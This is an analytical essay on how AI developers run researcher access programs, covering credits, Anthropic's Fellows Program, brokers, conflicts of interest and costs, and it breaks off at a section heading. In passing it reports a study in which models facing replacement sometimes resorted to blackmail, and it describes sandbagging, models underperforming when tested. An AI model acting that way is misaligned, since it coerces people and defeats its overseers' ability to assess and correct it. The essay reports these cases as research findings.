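# What AI developers gain by running their own researcher access programs

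## What an in-house access program is, and what a broker would take over

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that build large AI models run programs for researchers outside their own staff. The programs offer free use of the models, stipends, mentoring and, for a few people, early access to models not yet released to the public. Most are in-house access programs, in which the developer decides which outsiders get access or support, and on what terms. The alternative is a broker, an independent intermediary such as a university that takes over some of those decisions. Developers rarely explain why they do without one, so any account of what they gain has to draw on their published terms and on what happened afterwards, as well as on their statements.

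Whether a developer or a broker runs the access program matters for independent oversight, meaning scrutiny in which the developer cannot choose who examines it, limit their questions or withhold their findings. A developer that runs its own program may be able to do all three. It needs this control to get some of the benefits it wants from the program, but not others.

### What researchers can do without permission

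A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a closed-weight model as one that outsiders can reach only through an application programming interface (API) or something similar. An API lets a researcher's software send text to the model and get text back. A researcher with this kind of access, called black-box access, can see the model's outputs but cannot inspect its weights or the computations in between. Most current outside evaluations use black-box access.

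According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), a help page for applicants, anyone in a supported country can open an account and buy access without contacting the company first. This is enough for many studies. For example, a researcher with her own grant doesn't need the developer's program to measure whether a model's answers change with the wording of a question. She still has to follow the usage policy, which is awkward for anyone who studies jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

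Open-weight models give a researcher more access. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all publish weights, so she can download a model, retrain it and study its internals. Even fellows on Anthropic's own program work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago funding notice for students. Farquhar and Shah (2026), of Google DeepMind's safety team, write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they often have project ideas that gain little from being done inside a frontier lab, and that outsiders may be better placed to do them.

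The difficulty starts with questions about one particular closed model, such as what it can do with its safeguards off, what its unedited reasoning looks like, or whether it is already dangerous a month before release. Farquhar and Shah note that insiders have the frontier models, information about how the company produced them, and a great deal of computing power for such work. Published documents don't make up for outsiders' lack of access. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that they often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations. Only some of the companies let third parties test a model before deployment.

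Developers have reasons to limit outside access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. It also describes the drawbacks of giving them more: a third party with enough access could leak proprietary information, though this is unlikely, and supporting outsiders takes up staff time. These are reasons to limit how deep access goes, but not obviously reasons for the developer to choose who asks the questions, or which questions they ask.

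### Seven decision rights

Any access program, whoever runs it, has to assign seven choices.

- Admission: who gets in. Anthropic reviews applications for free API credits (prepaid use of its models) once a month, reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason, and explains none of its rejections. It cites the volume, sometimes thousands of applications in a week.
- Topic: what they may study. Anthropic's credits go to safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. OpenAI lists areas of interest for its own credit program, from interpretability to misuse, but welcomes proposals on other questions.
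- Depth of access: which versions of the model, and how much of its inner workings. The credit programs at Anthropic and OpenAI cover publicly available models only.
- Logs: who holds the record of a researcher's prompts and the model's answers, and who may read it. Anthropic's enforcement team acts when an account's prompts break the usage policy too often, and recipients of research credits get no exemption.
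- Publication: whether anyone but the researcher must read or approve the text before it appears.
- Money: who pays, how much, and with what strings. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 in credits; OpenAI gives up to $1,000, valid for a year.
- Termination: who can end the access, and who hears the appeal. In Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, the terms of its academic program let the company grant and remove credits at its discretion. OpenAI sends suspended researchers to its own help center.

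Access covers several rights, which are easy to divide between a researcher and a developer. A researcher who pays the ordinary price decides for herself whether to use the model, what to study and how to fund the work, within the usage policy. The developer still controls how deep her access goes, the logs, and when her access ends.

### One application, two routes

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a closed model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. She asks for $4,000 in credits, the model's chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering) and a checkpoint (a saved version from earlier in its development). Her request for the chain of thought is reasonable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside organizations direct access to the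 chain of thought because some cases of sandbagging might show up nowhere else.

Suppose first that the developer runs the program, on terms like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. The company whose model the researcher is testing then makes the decision at each step. She fills in its form, and its staff decide whether she and her topic deserve support. If they decline, she hears nothing. If they approve, she gets $1,000 and access to the public model, which is a quarter of the money she needs and doesn't include the deeper access. Non-public models go to a handful of pre-release testing partners through a separate process. Some of her test prompts look like misuse, and her account gets a warning. At Anthropic she could seek an exemption only if she already worked closely with an employee, who would start an internal approval process for her. If she eventually gets the checkpoint under a contract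 like those OpenAI uses for outside testers, she needs the company's written approval before she publishes.

The same application could instead go through a broker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers delegate the selection of researchers to independent third parties, such as universities or the National AI Research Resource (a US program that shares computing and data with researchers). It also proposes that researchers have a right to appeal if a company suspends their access. It cites a precedent in social media, where the University of Michigan acted as intermediary for research on Meta's user data. The remaining steps extend that proposal and are only one way to do it.

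The student applies to the university. Its reviewers judge her project against published criteria, and the developer has no vote on her or her topic. The developer does limit the depth of access, because it knows how much harm a leak would do, but it sets one general limit for everyone the broker admits, not a separate limit for each project. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer and the broker have to agree on how to handle the logs. One option is zero data retention, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor answers. Another is for the broker to keep the logs and pass on only signs of real abuse. When the paper is ready, the developer has a fixed period in which to point out trade secrets, and the broker settles any dispute. The developer may pay for the whole program if it pays into a common pool and has no say over individual awards. It may also cut off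 access immediately in an emergency, with the broker hearing any appeal.

A broker can leave the developer to fund the program, limit the depth of access and shut off access in an emergency. But under the definition of independent oversight, the developer can't decide who is admitted, what they study or whether they publish. Termination matters too, because a developer that can end a project whenever it likes, with no outside appeal, can take back every other power it has handed over.

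Brokers can also close. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which dates from October 2023, has more than $10 million in funding from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. A separate organization, the Meridian Institute, administered it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum attributes the change to the closure, not to any objection to brokers, but control of the money still passed from a separate organization to one that the same four companies founded.

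### What the developers offered in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most convenient overview of existing programs. In it, the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. MATS, in the table below, is a training program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors.

| Developer | Mentorship | Funding | Deep model access |
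|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-month fellowship; mentors at MATS | API credits, usually $1,000 | A few pre-release testing partners |
| OpenAI | Mentors at MATS | API credits up to $1,000; $7.5M to the UK-run Alignment Project | Selected third-party assessors |
| Google DeepMind | Mentors at MATS | Fund of $5M–$15M a year (unconfirmed) | Possible for recipients of that fund (unconfirmed) |
| Meta | None found | None found | Pre-release variants of its Muse Spark model for outside evaluators |
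| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | None found | None found | Open weights; DeepSeek also releases training checkpoints |

The Anthropic row matches the company's own pages. The OpenAI row omits a Safety Fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 6, two months before the cut-off. The fellowship provides a stipend, computing support, mentors and API credits, but no access to internal systems.

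The Google DeepMind row has the weakest sourcing. MATS's *Google DeepMind* page confirms the mentoring, but for the fund, the institute links only to a third-party site about AI safety grants. The grants directory Granted AI has removed its own entry for a fund of nearly the same name because it could not confirm the fund against an official source. The fund may have existed, but neither the $5M–$15M figure nor the deep access that supposedly comes with it is supported well enough to rely on.

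Google DeepMind does confirm funding in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announces a call of up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency are partners, and Google.org is a supporter. The announcement does not give Google DeepMind's own share. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. The call opened on June 11, too late for the index. Google also runs a credit program for academics in all sciences, which the institute does not list. The program was still open according to a copy of Google's page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) carried in late June.

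More broadly, the table is limited by how the institute defines good support. The definition covers mentoring, money and depth of access, but not who picks the researchers or approves their papers, so a company can earn credit for a program it controls entirely.

### What a developer might gain, and how anyone would know

A developer that runs its own program can gain five benefits. It gets recruits, because months of supervised work are a better test than an interview. It gains influence over research topics, since researchers who are short of money tend to choose topics that come with credits. It gains some control over when and how findings appear, through review clauses and by choosing when to open the model. It collects records of how skilled outsiders use its models, including how they try to break them. And it earns goodwill from the public, regulators and people who compile indexes.

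That a benefit exists does not make it the reason for the program, and the evidence on motives comes in three grades.

Companies sometimes state their motive. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it wrote that supporting newcomers speeds up progress on its own safety priorities and widens the pool of researchers. Farquhar and Shah call advising outside projects a substantial investment in the field. These statements are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show that it is the only one.

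Sometimes an observer has to infer a developer's motive from its contract terms. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require testers to get its written approval before publishing. OpenAI says the purpose is to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit approval to those grounds. The wording shows that OpenAI could withhold approval for other reasons, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI wants to.

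The weakest inferences about a program's purpose are those drawn from its outcomes. Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time, so the fellowship yields recruits, but Anthropic may or may not have designed it for that.

### Conflicts of interest, and three questions for each case

Medicine has dealt with company-funded research for much longer than AI has, and its standard vocabulary is useful here. In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee defined the central term, "conflict of interest," in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under its definition, a professional has a conflict when her circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly sway how she judges or acts on a primary one. For a researcher who tests a model, the primary interest is valid research. Her secondary interests might be next year's credits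 or a job at the company.

In the committee's account, a secondary interest is usually legitimate, even desirable, and becomes objectionable only when it outweighs the primary one. A conflict of interest depends on the circumstances and exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. The committee focused on circumstances because outsiders can rarely establish motives reliably, and it judged the motives behind institutional decisions to be even harder to discern. Even a small sum, such as a thousand dollars in credits, can create a conflict, since the committee cites research suggesting that gifts of little value can sway decisions without the recipient noticing.

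If motives mostly can't be determined, it makes more sense to ask what each benefit depends on. We can do this mainly by asking three questions.

Developers do not seem to need control over findings to benefit from recruitment, because a mentor learns how good a fellow is whatever the experiment's result.

Some of the benefits a developer gains from an access program depend on what the researchers find. The developer still has its usage records after a damaging paper, but it may well lose the goodwill. When a benefit depends on favorable findings, the developer has a secondary interest in the result, and its control over admission or publication becomes a serious concern.

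Disclosure matters because readers can make allowance for credits or a review clause if they know about them. OpenAI does fairly well on disclosure because it published excerpts from its testers' contracts in November 2025, although the clause it disclosed gives it a veto.

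## Anthropic's Fellows Program and the hiring of researchers

Recruits are the easiest of the five benefits to count, and Anthropic has published enough figures for a rough count. Its Fellows Program pays people from other technical fields to spend several months on AI research, guided by Anthropic staff. The program began in December 2024, according to Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. Anthropic at first presented it mainly as a way to bring more people into AI safety, but in later job notices the company says openly that it wants to hire fellows.

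### How a fellowship works

Candidates apply through Constellation, a separate organization that Anthropic calls its official recruiting partner. Constellation also runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley. It manages the applications and interviews, which consist of a reference check, technical tests and a research discussion. Candidates don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, but they must program fluently in Python and already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

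Constellation works on Anthropic's behalf, though it looks a little like a broker, and it has no stated role in choosing topics. Anthropic does that internally. In 2025 it advertised for someone to lead the program, with duties that included collecting project proposals from its own researchers, gathering feedback on them and coordinating the choice of the best. According to Anthropic's current call for applicants, mentors then pitch their ideas to the fellows, and each fellow picks a project and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows therefore choose mostly among questions that Anthropic's staff already think are worth asking.

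A fellow works full-time for four months in Berkeley, in London or from home. She receives $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. When Anthropic launched the program, it told applicants that it would not officially employ them. It wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The goal is now a public output, such as a paper.

Fellows work mainly with open models and public APIs, so they gain a mentor, money and computing power, but not inside access. The program probably won't suit a researcher whose study requires Anthropic's unreleased models.

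The fellows' work can still be useful to the company. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to more dangerous models. Other fellows built a method that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and released it for anyone to use.

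### What the figures count

Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows in the first cohort, and more than 200 people have now taken part. The success rates it quotes have changed, partly because it has changed what it counts.

| Anthropic's statement | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, 2024 | Goal of a first-author or joint first-author paper for every fellow | No offers guaranteed |
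| Job notice, January 2026 deadline | Over 80% produced papers in previous cohorts | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| Job notice, May 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
| Current call, October 2026 deadline | Over 65% of fellows published work | Over 35% of past fellows joined full-time |

The 80% figure probably describes only the first cohort. Rumage attributes it to that cohort, and by May 2026 Anthropic was attributing it to just one earlier cohort, in a notice for economics and policy fellows. The figure might have dropped to 65% because later fellows were less productive, but recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and publishing a paper is harder than producing one.

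The job figures are harder to reconcile. Some fellows presumably turn Anthropic down, so an offer rate of 40% and a joining rate of 35% could both be true of much the same group. The 25–50% range looks like the spread between cohorts, although Anthropic doesn't explain it. Multiplying the 35% joining rate by the total of 200 gives about 70 hires, but this is only a rough estimate because the rate covers past cohorts, whereas the total may include people who are still in the program.

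In the 2025 advertisement, Anthropic credited collaborations through the Fellows Program "and similar programs" with a majority of recent research papers and new hires on its Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. The claim is hard to check. Anthropic gave no counts, its phrase "in recent months" could mean a short period, and the similar programs may well include independent ones such as MATS, where Anthropic researchers are also mentors.

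The same advertisement is better evidence about motive than the hiring rate alone. It lists recruiting and the "talent pipeline" among the lead's responsibilities, including helping to place successful fellows in full-time roles at Anthropic and other safety organizations. The selection criteria also shifted toward hiring. In 2024, Anthropic wanted people who were excited about doing safety research full-time, including after the fellowship, and it mentioned that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. In the notice with the January 2026 deadline, it wanted people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic." Hiring is now a stated purpose of the program, alongside training people for the wider field.

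The program also recruits researchers outside safety. By May 2026 it had five tracks: safety, security, economics and societal impacts, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and machine-learning systems and performance. A company needs skills in the last two areas to make its models more capable as well as safer.

### What a hire costs

We can estimate what Anthropic spends on each researcher it recruits this way. Four months is about 17 weeks, so the stipend comes to 17 × $3,850 = $65,450, in line with Rumage's figure of a little over $65,000. Computing and other research expenses add 4 × $15,000 = $60,000. Direct spending is therefore about $125,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join, Anthropic pays for nearly three fellowships to get one hire:

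$125,450 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $358,000

The cost per offer is about $251,000 if 50% of fellows receive offers and about $502,000 if 25% do. Both percentages come from the May 2026 notice. The cost per hire would be somewhat higher in each case because the percentages count offers, not hires.

Recruiting one researcher through the Fellows Program costs about a year's pay, judging by what Anthropic offers specialists elsewhere. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two separate programs in which specialists will spend four months building tests and training tasks for Claude, Anthropic's model. They will earn between $100,000 and $167,000, or $300,000 to $500,000 at an annual rate. The Fellows Program also lets Anthropic watch a recruit work for four months before deciding whether to hire her.

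The sum leaves out several costs, and the biggest is probably mentors' time. Suppose a mentor costs the company $500,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time on one fellow. That adds about $33,000 per fellow, or $95,000 per hire, and brings the total per hire to roughly $450,000. Both inputs are guesses, but close mentoring must be expensive. The program lead's salary adds much less. Anthropic advertised the job at $210,000 to $435,000 a year, and spread over 200 fellows in about a year and a half, even the top salary adds only around $10,000 per hire. Benefits, office space and whatever Anthropic pays Constellation would add to the total.

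The calculation also counts the program's whole cost as a recruitment cost, as though the research had no value. Anthropic gets papers, at least one security method that it uses in its own safeguards, and four months of work from fellows who never join the company. If the research alone is worth $125,000 per fellow to Anthropic, the recruits cost it nothing extra.

Some of these fellows would have ended up at Anthropic anyway. If a fellow would have applied for an ordinary job there and got it, the program gave the company information about her but not an additional recruit. Anthropic hasn't published anything that would let outsiders estimate how many fellows this applies to.

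### Whether recruiting needs an in-house program

Anthropic might find many of the same people without running the program itself. MATS is a useful comparison because it is an independent nonprofit whose mentors come from both AI developers and organizations that don't build frontier models, such as Redwood Research. For its ten-week autumn 2026 program, MATS offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. The stipend and computing come to about $30,000 per fellow, a quarter of what Anthropic spends.

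Donors cover at least some of the cost of MATS. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed MATS's co-director for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, said he had donated himself and had supported MATS as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A developer whose employee mentors at MATS may therefore get ten or twelve weeks with a possible recruit while contributing little more than the mentor's time.

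An unsigned analysis of MATS selection data describes who decided what in summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. MATS screened them centrally, partly with a language model, and the remaining applicants chose mentors. Each mentor's group ranked its own applicants, and about 120 people got offers. MATS had taken over the early screening and the funding, but mentors still had a large say in whom they worked with, which is most of what a developer needs for recruitment.

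The figures on where MATS alumni work are good news for the field, but they don't settle the comparison. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 program, it counted 446 fellows over four years. It reported that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. In another notice for the same program, MATS said these percentages cover people who finished before 2025.

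*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) describes an older and more detailed survey, which 72 people answered, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programs. About 49% of respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control (preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. MATS lists three such alumni in the same report, including two who answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. More than half of the alumni didn't respond, and those who had left the field were probably the least likely to.

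These figures group alumni by type of work rather than by company, so they don't show how many Anthropic hired. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, doesn't establish which labs hired from which fellowships. A direct comparison with Anthropic's 35% would require the share of Anthropic-mentored MATS fellows who later joined Anthropic, which MATS and Anthropic could presumably calculate together.

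An in-house program probably makes hiring easier. Anthropic gets four months with each fellow, instead of the ten or twelve weeks typical at MATS, and all the projects fit its priorities. Its fellows also have less contact with competing employers. MATS fellows meet mentors from several companies, and MATS once arranged a formal visit to Google DeepMind's London offices, where fellows could pitch their projects to safety researchers. Having candidates to itself is convenient for Anthropic, but the company could recruit without it.

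Anthropic doesn't seem to object to intermediaries in general, either. In June 2026 it announced Claude Corps, a $150 million program that will place 1,000 people with nonprofits to help them use AI (AP, *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, 2026). Anthropic pays and leads the overall strategy. According to Anthropic's *Prospective Fellows*, the nonprofit CodePath recruits, trains and employs the fellows, while Social Finance administers the philanthropic money and leads the evaluation. The first cohort starts on October 19, so it's too early to know how well this works. Claude Corps fellows also won't be researching Anthropic's models, so the company risks less by letting someone else choose them. Still, it let other organizations handle admission and evaluation for a program several times the size of the Fellows Program.

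### Job prospects and candor

The main worry about recruiting through research is that people who hope for a job will avoid unwelcome questions. If a fellow wants to stay at Anthropic, her mentor's opinion will probably count for a lot when the company decides whether to hire her. She might have to choose between a project from the list, which tests whether all developers' models share some flaw, and one of her own, which tests whether Anthropic kept a promise about its safeguards. She has a conflict of interest in the medical sense, because she could choose the first project without anyone warning her off the second, and perhaps without noticing why she prefers it.

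In its May 2026 notice, Anthropic asked for economics and policy fellows who are "able to take direction and contribute to team priorities" and don't need to pursue their own agenda. This is a normal requirement for joining a team, but it favors people who will accept the company's questions. However, the same list also asks for people who are good at writing up results "even when they're null or unexpected."

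Fellows have published uncomfortable findings. In one project, they put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. Anthropic features the study in its call for new fellows. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told AP that the company runs its research and business teams separately and wants to be open when its researchers find AI doing bad things.

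The blackmail study is good evidence that the company doesn't suppress every embarrassing finding. It is weaker evidence about which questions fellows choose, because Anthropic has built much of its reputation on warning that AI is dangerous, and a finding that everyone's models can behave badly supports that message as well as embarrassing the company. A better test would be a fellow's paper showing that Anthropic's safeguards or policies fail where a rival's work. None of the projects that Anthropic describes in its current call does this. But these highlights, which the company chose, are a poor sample of the work of 200 people, and the rest may include such a paper.

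The publication rate doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves out projects that no mentor pitched and no fellow dared to suggest. If over 65% of fellows publish, most of the projects they start reach the public, and many of the others probably failed or aren't finished, as in any research program.

Defenders of the program can also point out that only a little over 35% of fellows join Anthropic. The company says it has supported many of the others into safety work at other organizations, although it gives no number. People who train with developers' staff can also end up examining developers. MATS has had many mentors from AI companies, and its alumni include Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research and Joseph Bloom, who according to MATS leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Without programs like these, fewer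 people would be able to do such work.

This benefits the field, but it doesn't remove the incentive during the fellowship, when fellows don't yet know whether they will be among the third who join Anthropic. The odds are good enough that many will hope for an offer, so the prospect of a job could affect far more people than Anthropic hires. OpenAI's newer Safety Fellowship could have the same effect if its fellows see it as a way into the company.

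People who already work at a developer have even more to lose by speaking out. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" as he resigned in September 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He may have held back until then, or he may equally have changed his mind and left for that reason. This is one case, and he was an employee rather than a fellow, so it is weak evidence about the program.

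An independent fellowship would reduce this pressure without ending it. MATS fellows want jobs too, often at the same companies. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how to prepare candidates better for employment. Of the 106 alumni in the unsigned analysis, 21 said a reference from their mentor was one of the ways MATS had helped them. But a MATS fellow needn't depend on any one developer. She can choose a mentor at Redwood Research or the UK AI Security Institute, where a careful paper about Anthropic's failings might improve her chances of a job.

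Nobody seems to have measured how much job prospects affect what fellows study. Researchers could compare the projects of MATS fellows whose mentors work for developers with those of fellows whose mentors don't, ideally after asking all the fellows at the start where they hope to work. Studies of social media research have looked at company ties across a field, but not at a fellowship like this one. Until someone makes the comparison, it is reasonable to read a fellow's paper much as one would a paper by Anthropic's staff. The findings may be sound, and even unflattering to Anthropic, but the company had a large part in choosing the question.

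## Research credits, OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and the choice of questions

Each Anthropic fellow needs a mentor for four months, which limits how many fellows the company can support. Providing API credits takes far less staff time, so a developer can offer them to many more researchers. Credits probably help little with recruiting, since nobody at the company has to work with the recipients. But they can give the developer some influence over which questions researchers ask, and they bring it goodwill.

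### The rules of the credit programs

OpenAI reviews applications to its Researcher Access Program four times a year, and it particularly wants to help early-stage researchers who have little money. Applicants need an affiliation with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers check whether the institution is genuine and whether the proposal fits the program's "objectives and research priorities." OpenAI grants up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months, and it doesn't top them up or extend them. Researchers who run out have to apply again and describe their progress.

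Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has a narrower scope, and Anthropic doesn't say on its help page which safety and alignment topics it considers "high priority." Applicants can guess from what Anthropic publishes, which probably makes their proposals a little more like the company's own research.

A program with so many applicants has to reject most of them. Giving $1,000 in credits to each of 2,000 applicants a month would cost $2 million a month at list prices. A broker would also have to reject most applicants, but it could publish its criteria and would have no stake in which topics were studied.

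Anthropic already delegates a small part of the choice. A research program with many members can apply for one shared account and, if approved, divide the credits among them as it sees fit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a larger version of this, in which partner organizations would authorize their own networks of researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. At least for credits, a broker wouldn't need many new procedures.

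Anthropic runs a separate program, AI for Science, for researchers who want to use its models as a tool. In the official rules, last updated in February 2026, Anthropic reserves the right to choose the winners "in its sole discretion." It also promises an "objective evaluation" of each application, with credits going to the highest scorers. These clauses don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can score applications fairly and still make the final decision. But the rules don't include a scoring scheme, and every decision is final, so a rejected applicant can't check whether the evaluation was objective.

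When it launched the program, Anthropic named three criteria: the applicant's contributions to science, the project's likely impact, and how much AI could speed it up. The last criterion makes sense for a program meant to accelerate science, but it also favors projects in which Claude is likely to look useful over projects that test whether Claude is useful. Anthropic also screens applications for biosecurity risks, which is a good reason to have an expert vet them, but the expert doesn't need to work for Anthropic.

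In return for the science credits, recipients grant Anthropic a perpetual license to study the data they generate and train models on it. They also agree to take part in surveys and interviews, and to let the company use their names and photographs in advertising, worldwide and forever, where the law allows. The help page for the safety credits lists no such conditions.

### How OpenAI's list of topics changed

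In an older form, the *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI said it was "currently prioritizing" a list of areas but welcomed other questions. Applicants picked an area, described their question, hypotheses and design, estimated a budget, and could cite earlier work. OpenAI now calls the list "areas of interest" and ends it with "Other." The new wording may not mean much, because OpenAI's reviewers still judge proposals against the program's research priorities.

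OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* contains an earlier version of the list, with seven entries. Six are still on the current list: alignment, fairness and representation, interdisciplinary research, interpretability, misuse and robustness. OpenAI has dropped the seventh, "model exploration," which covered models' capabilities and limits, and has added societal impact, including how AI affects different groups of people.

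OpenAI probably still wants to pay for research on its models' limitations, since the rest of the list includes topics that could expose them. Under robustness, OpenAI asks how models cope with rephrased questions and hostile inputs, and under misuse it asks how people could abuse its API. Research on societal impact could also embarrass the company. The list may leave out open-ended exploration because that made more sense when large language models were new.

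One change clearly helps applicants. OpenAI used to reply only to the people it selected, and it now promises everyone an email after the review.

### How selection changes what a field publishes

A developer can change what a field publishes without altering any results. Suppose 100 researchers apply for credits. Half propose topics on the developer's list, such as jailbreaks, and half propose something else, such as whether the company's advertising misleads customers. The developer funds 20 projects, all on listed topics. Suppose 80% of researchers with credits finish and publish a paper, while 30% of those without credits do so using their own money or someone else's.

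With no credits at all, the field gets 15 papers on listed topics and 15 on other topics. With the 20 grants, it gets:

Listed topics: (20 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.3) = 16 + 9 = 25 papers

Other topics: 50 × 0.3 = 15 papers

| What happens to the 20 grants | Papers on listed topics | Papers on other topics | Share on listed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer gives none | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| A lottery distributes them evenly | 20 | 20 | 50% |
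| The developer funds only listed topics | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| The same, after 10 applicants switch to listed topics | 28 | 12 | 70% |

The credits add ten papers whether the developer or a lottery hands them out. When the developer chooses, all ten are on its own topics. No other papers are lost at this stage, and every finding may be sound, but five in eight papers in the field are now on the developer's topics. The number of papers on other topics falls only when researchers respond to the incentive, as in the last row, where ten researchers have noticed what gets funded and changed their plans.

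Selection can also change how critical the literature looks. Suppose one paper in five on listed topics embarrasses the company, compared with three in five on other topics. Without credits, 12 papers out of 30 are embarrassing, or 40%. If the developer funds ten more papers, all on listed topics, 14 out of 40 are embarrassing, or 35%. The credits add two embarrassing papers but lower the overall share. A lottery would have kept it at 40%.

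The result depends heavily on how many projects fail for lack of credits. If 70% of researchers would publish without credits, instead of 30%, funding only listed topics gives 37 papers on those topics and 35 on others, so the developer's topics make up 51% of the total.

Food industry sponsorship shows what selective funding can look like. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of research projects that the food industry sponsored. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed foods. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred to fund research into causes of obesity other than their products. But the percentages don't show what the researchers would have studied without the money. Research on social media companies goes further by measuring differences in topic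 across a field.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI companies' own safety research focuses more on alignment and testing before release than on problems after release, such as bias. A credit program limited to a company's priorities could spread that emphasis to universities. OpenAI's program will probably do this less than Anthropic's, because it includes fairness and societal impact and accepts other proposals. Neither company's rules state how many awards it makes or how it divides them among topics, so outsiders can't calculate the size of the effect.

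### What $1,000 buys

How much research $1,000 buys depends on the kind of study. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token question with a 300-token answer costs one cent, so $1,000 buys 100,000 questions and answers. That is enough for a large study of bias, or of how wording affects answers, although a model that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

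Studies of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, can use up the money much faster. *CFAgentBench* (2026) estimates that running Claude Opus 4.8 five times on each of 40 construction-finance tasks would cost about $57, so a grant would still pay for 17 rounds. But *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that one run of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that a related test that includes images costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report spending about $40,000, the equivalent of 40 grants, to run nine models through nine tests.

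An offer of $1,000 in credits is unlikely to change what a professor with her own funding studies, but it might well sway a student with no research budget who is choosing between two small projects, only one of which would qualify. OpenAI especially wants to fund people in the student's position. Its reasons may be entirely generous, but these are also the applicants a small grant can influence most.

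It isn't clear how often this happens. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of people who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, points out that there is little research on how academics decide whether to seek company funding.

Ordinary paid access further limits the developer's influence, because a rejected applicant can still use the same models for her study if she can afford the full price. A developer would have far more power over topics if it offered something researchers couldn't buy, such as unreleased models, only to people with approved questions.

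Credits can also influence a researcher for longer than one project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) compares access programs at several companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Each program supports a single project or gives a fixed amount of credit, after which researchers have to apply again. When reapplying to OpenAI, a researcher who has found something damaging to the company would have to describe it as progress. OpenAI may well fund her again, but she can't be sure it will when she decides how to word her first paper.

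### OpenAI's policy on critical research

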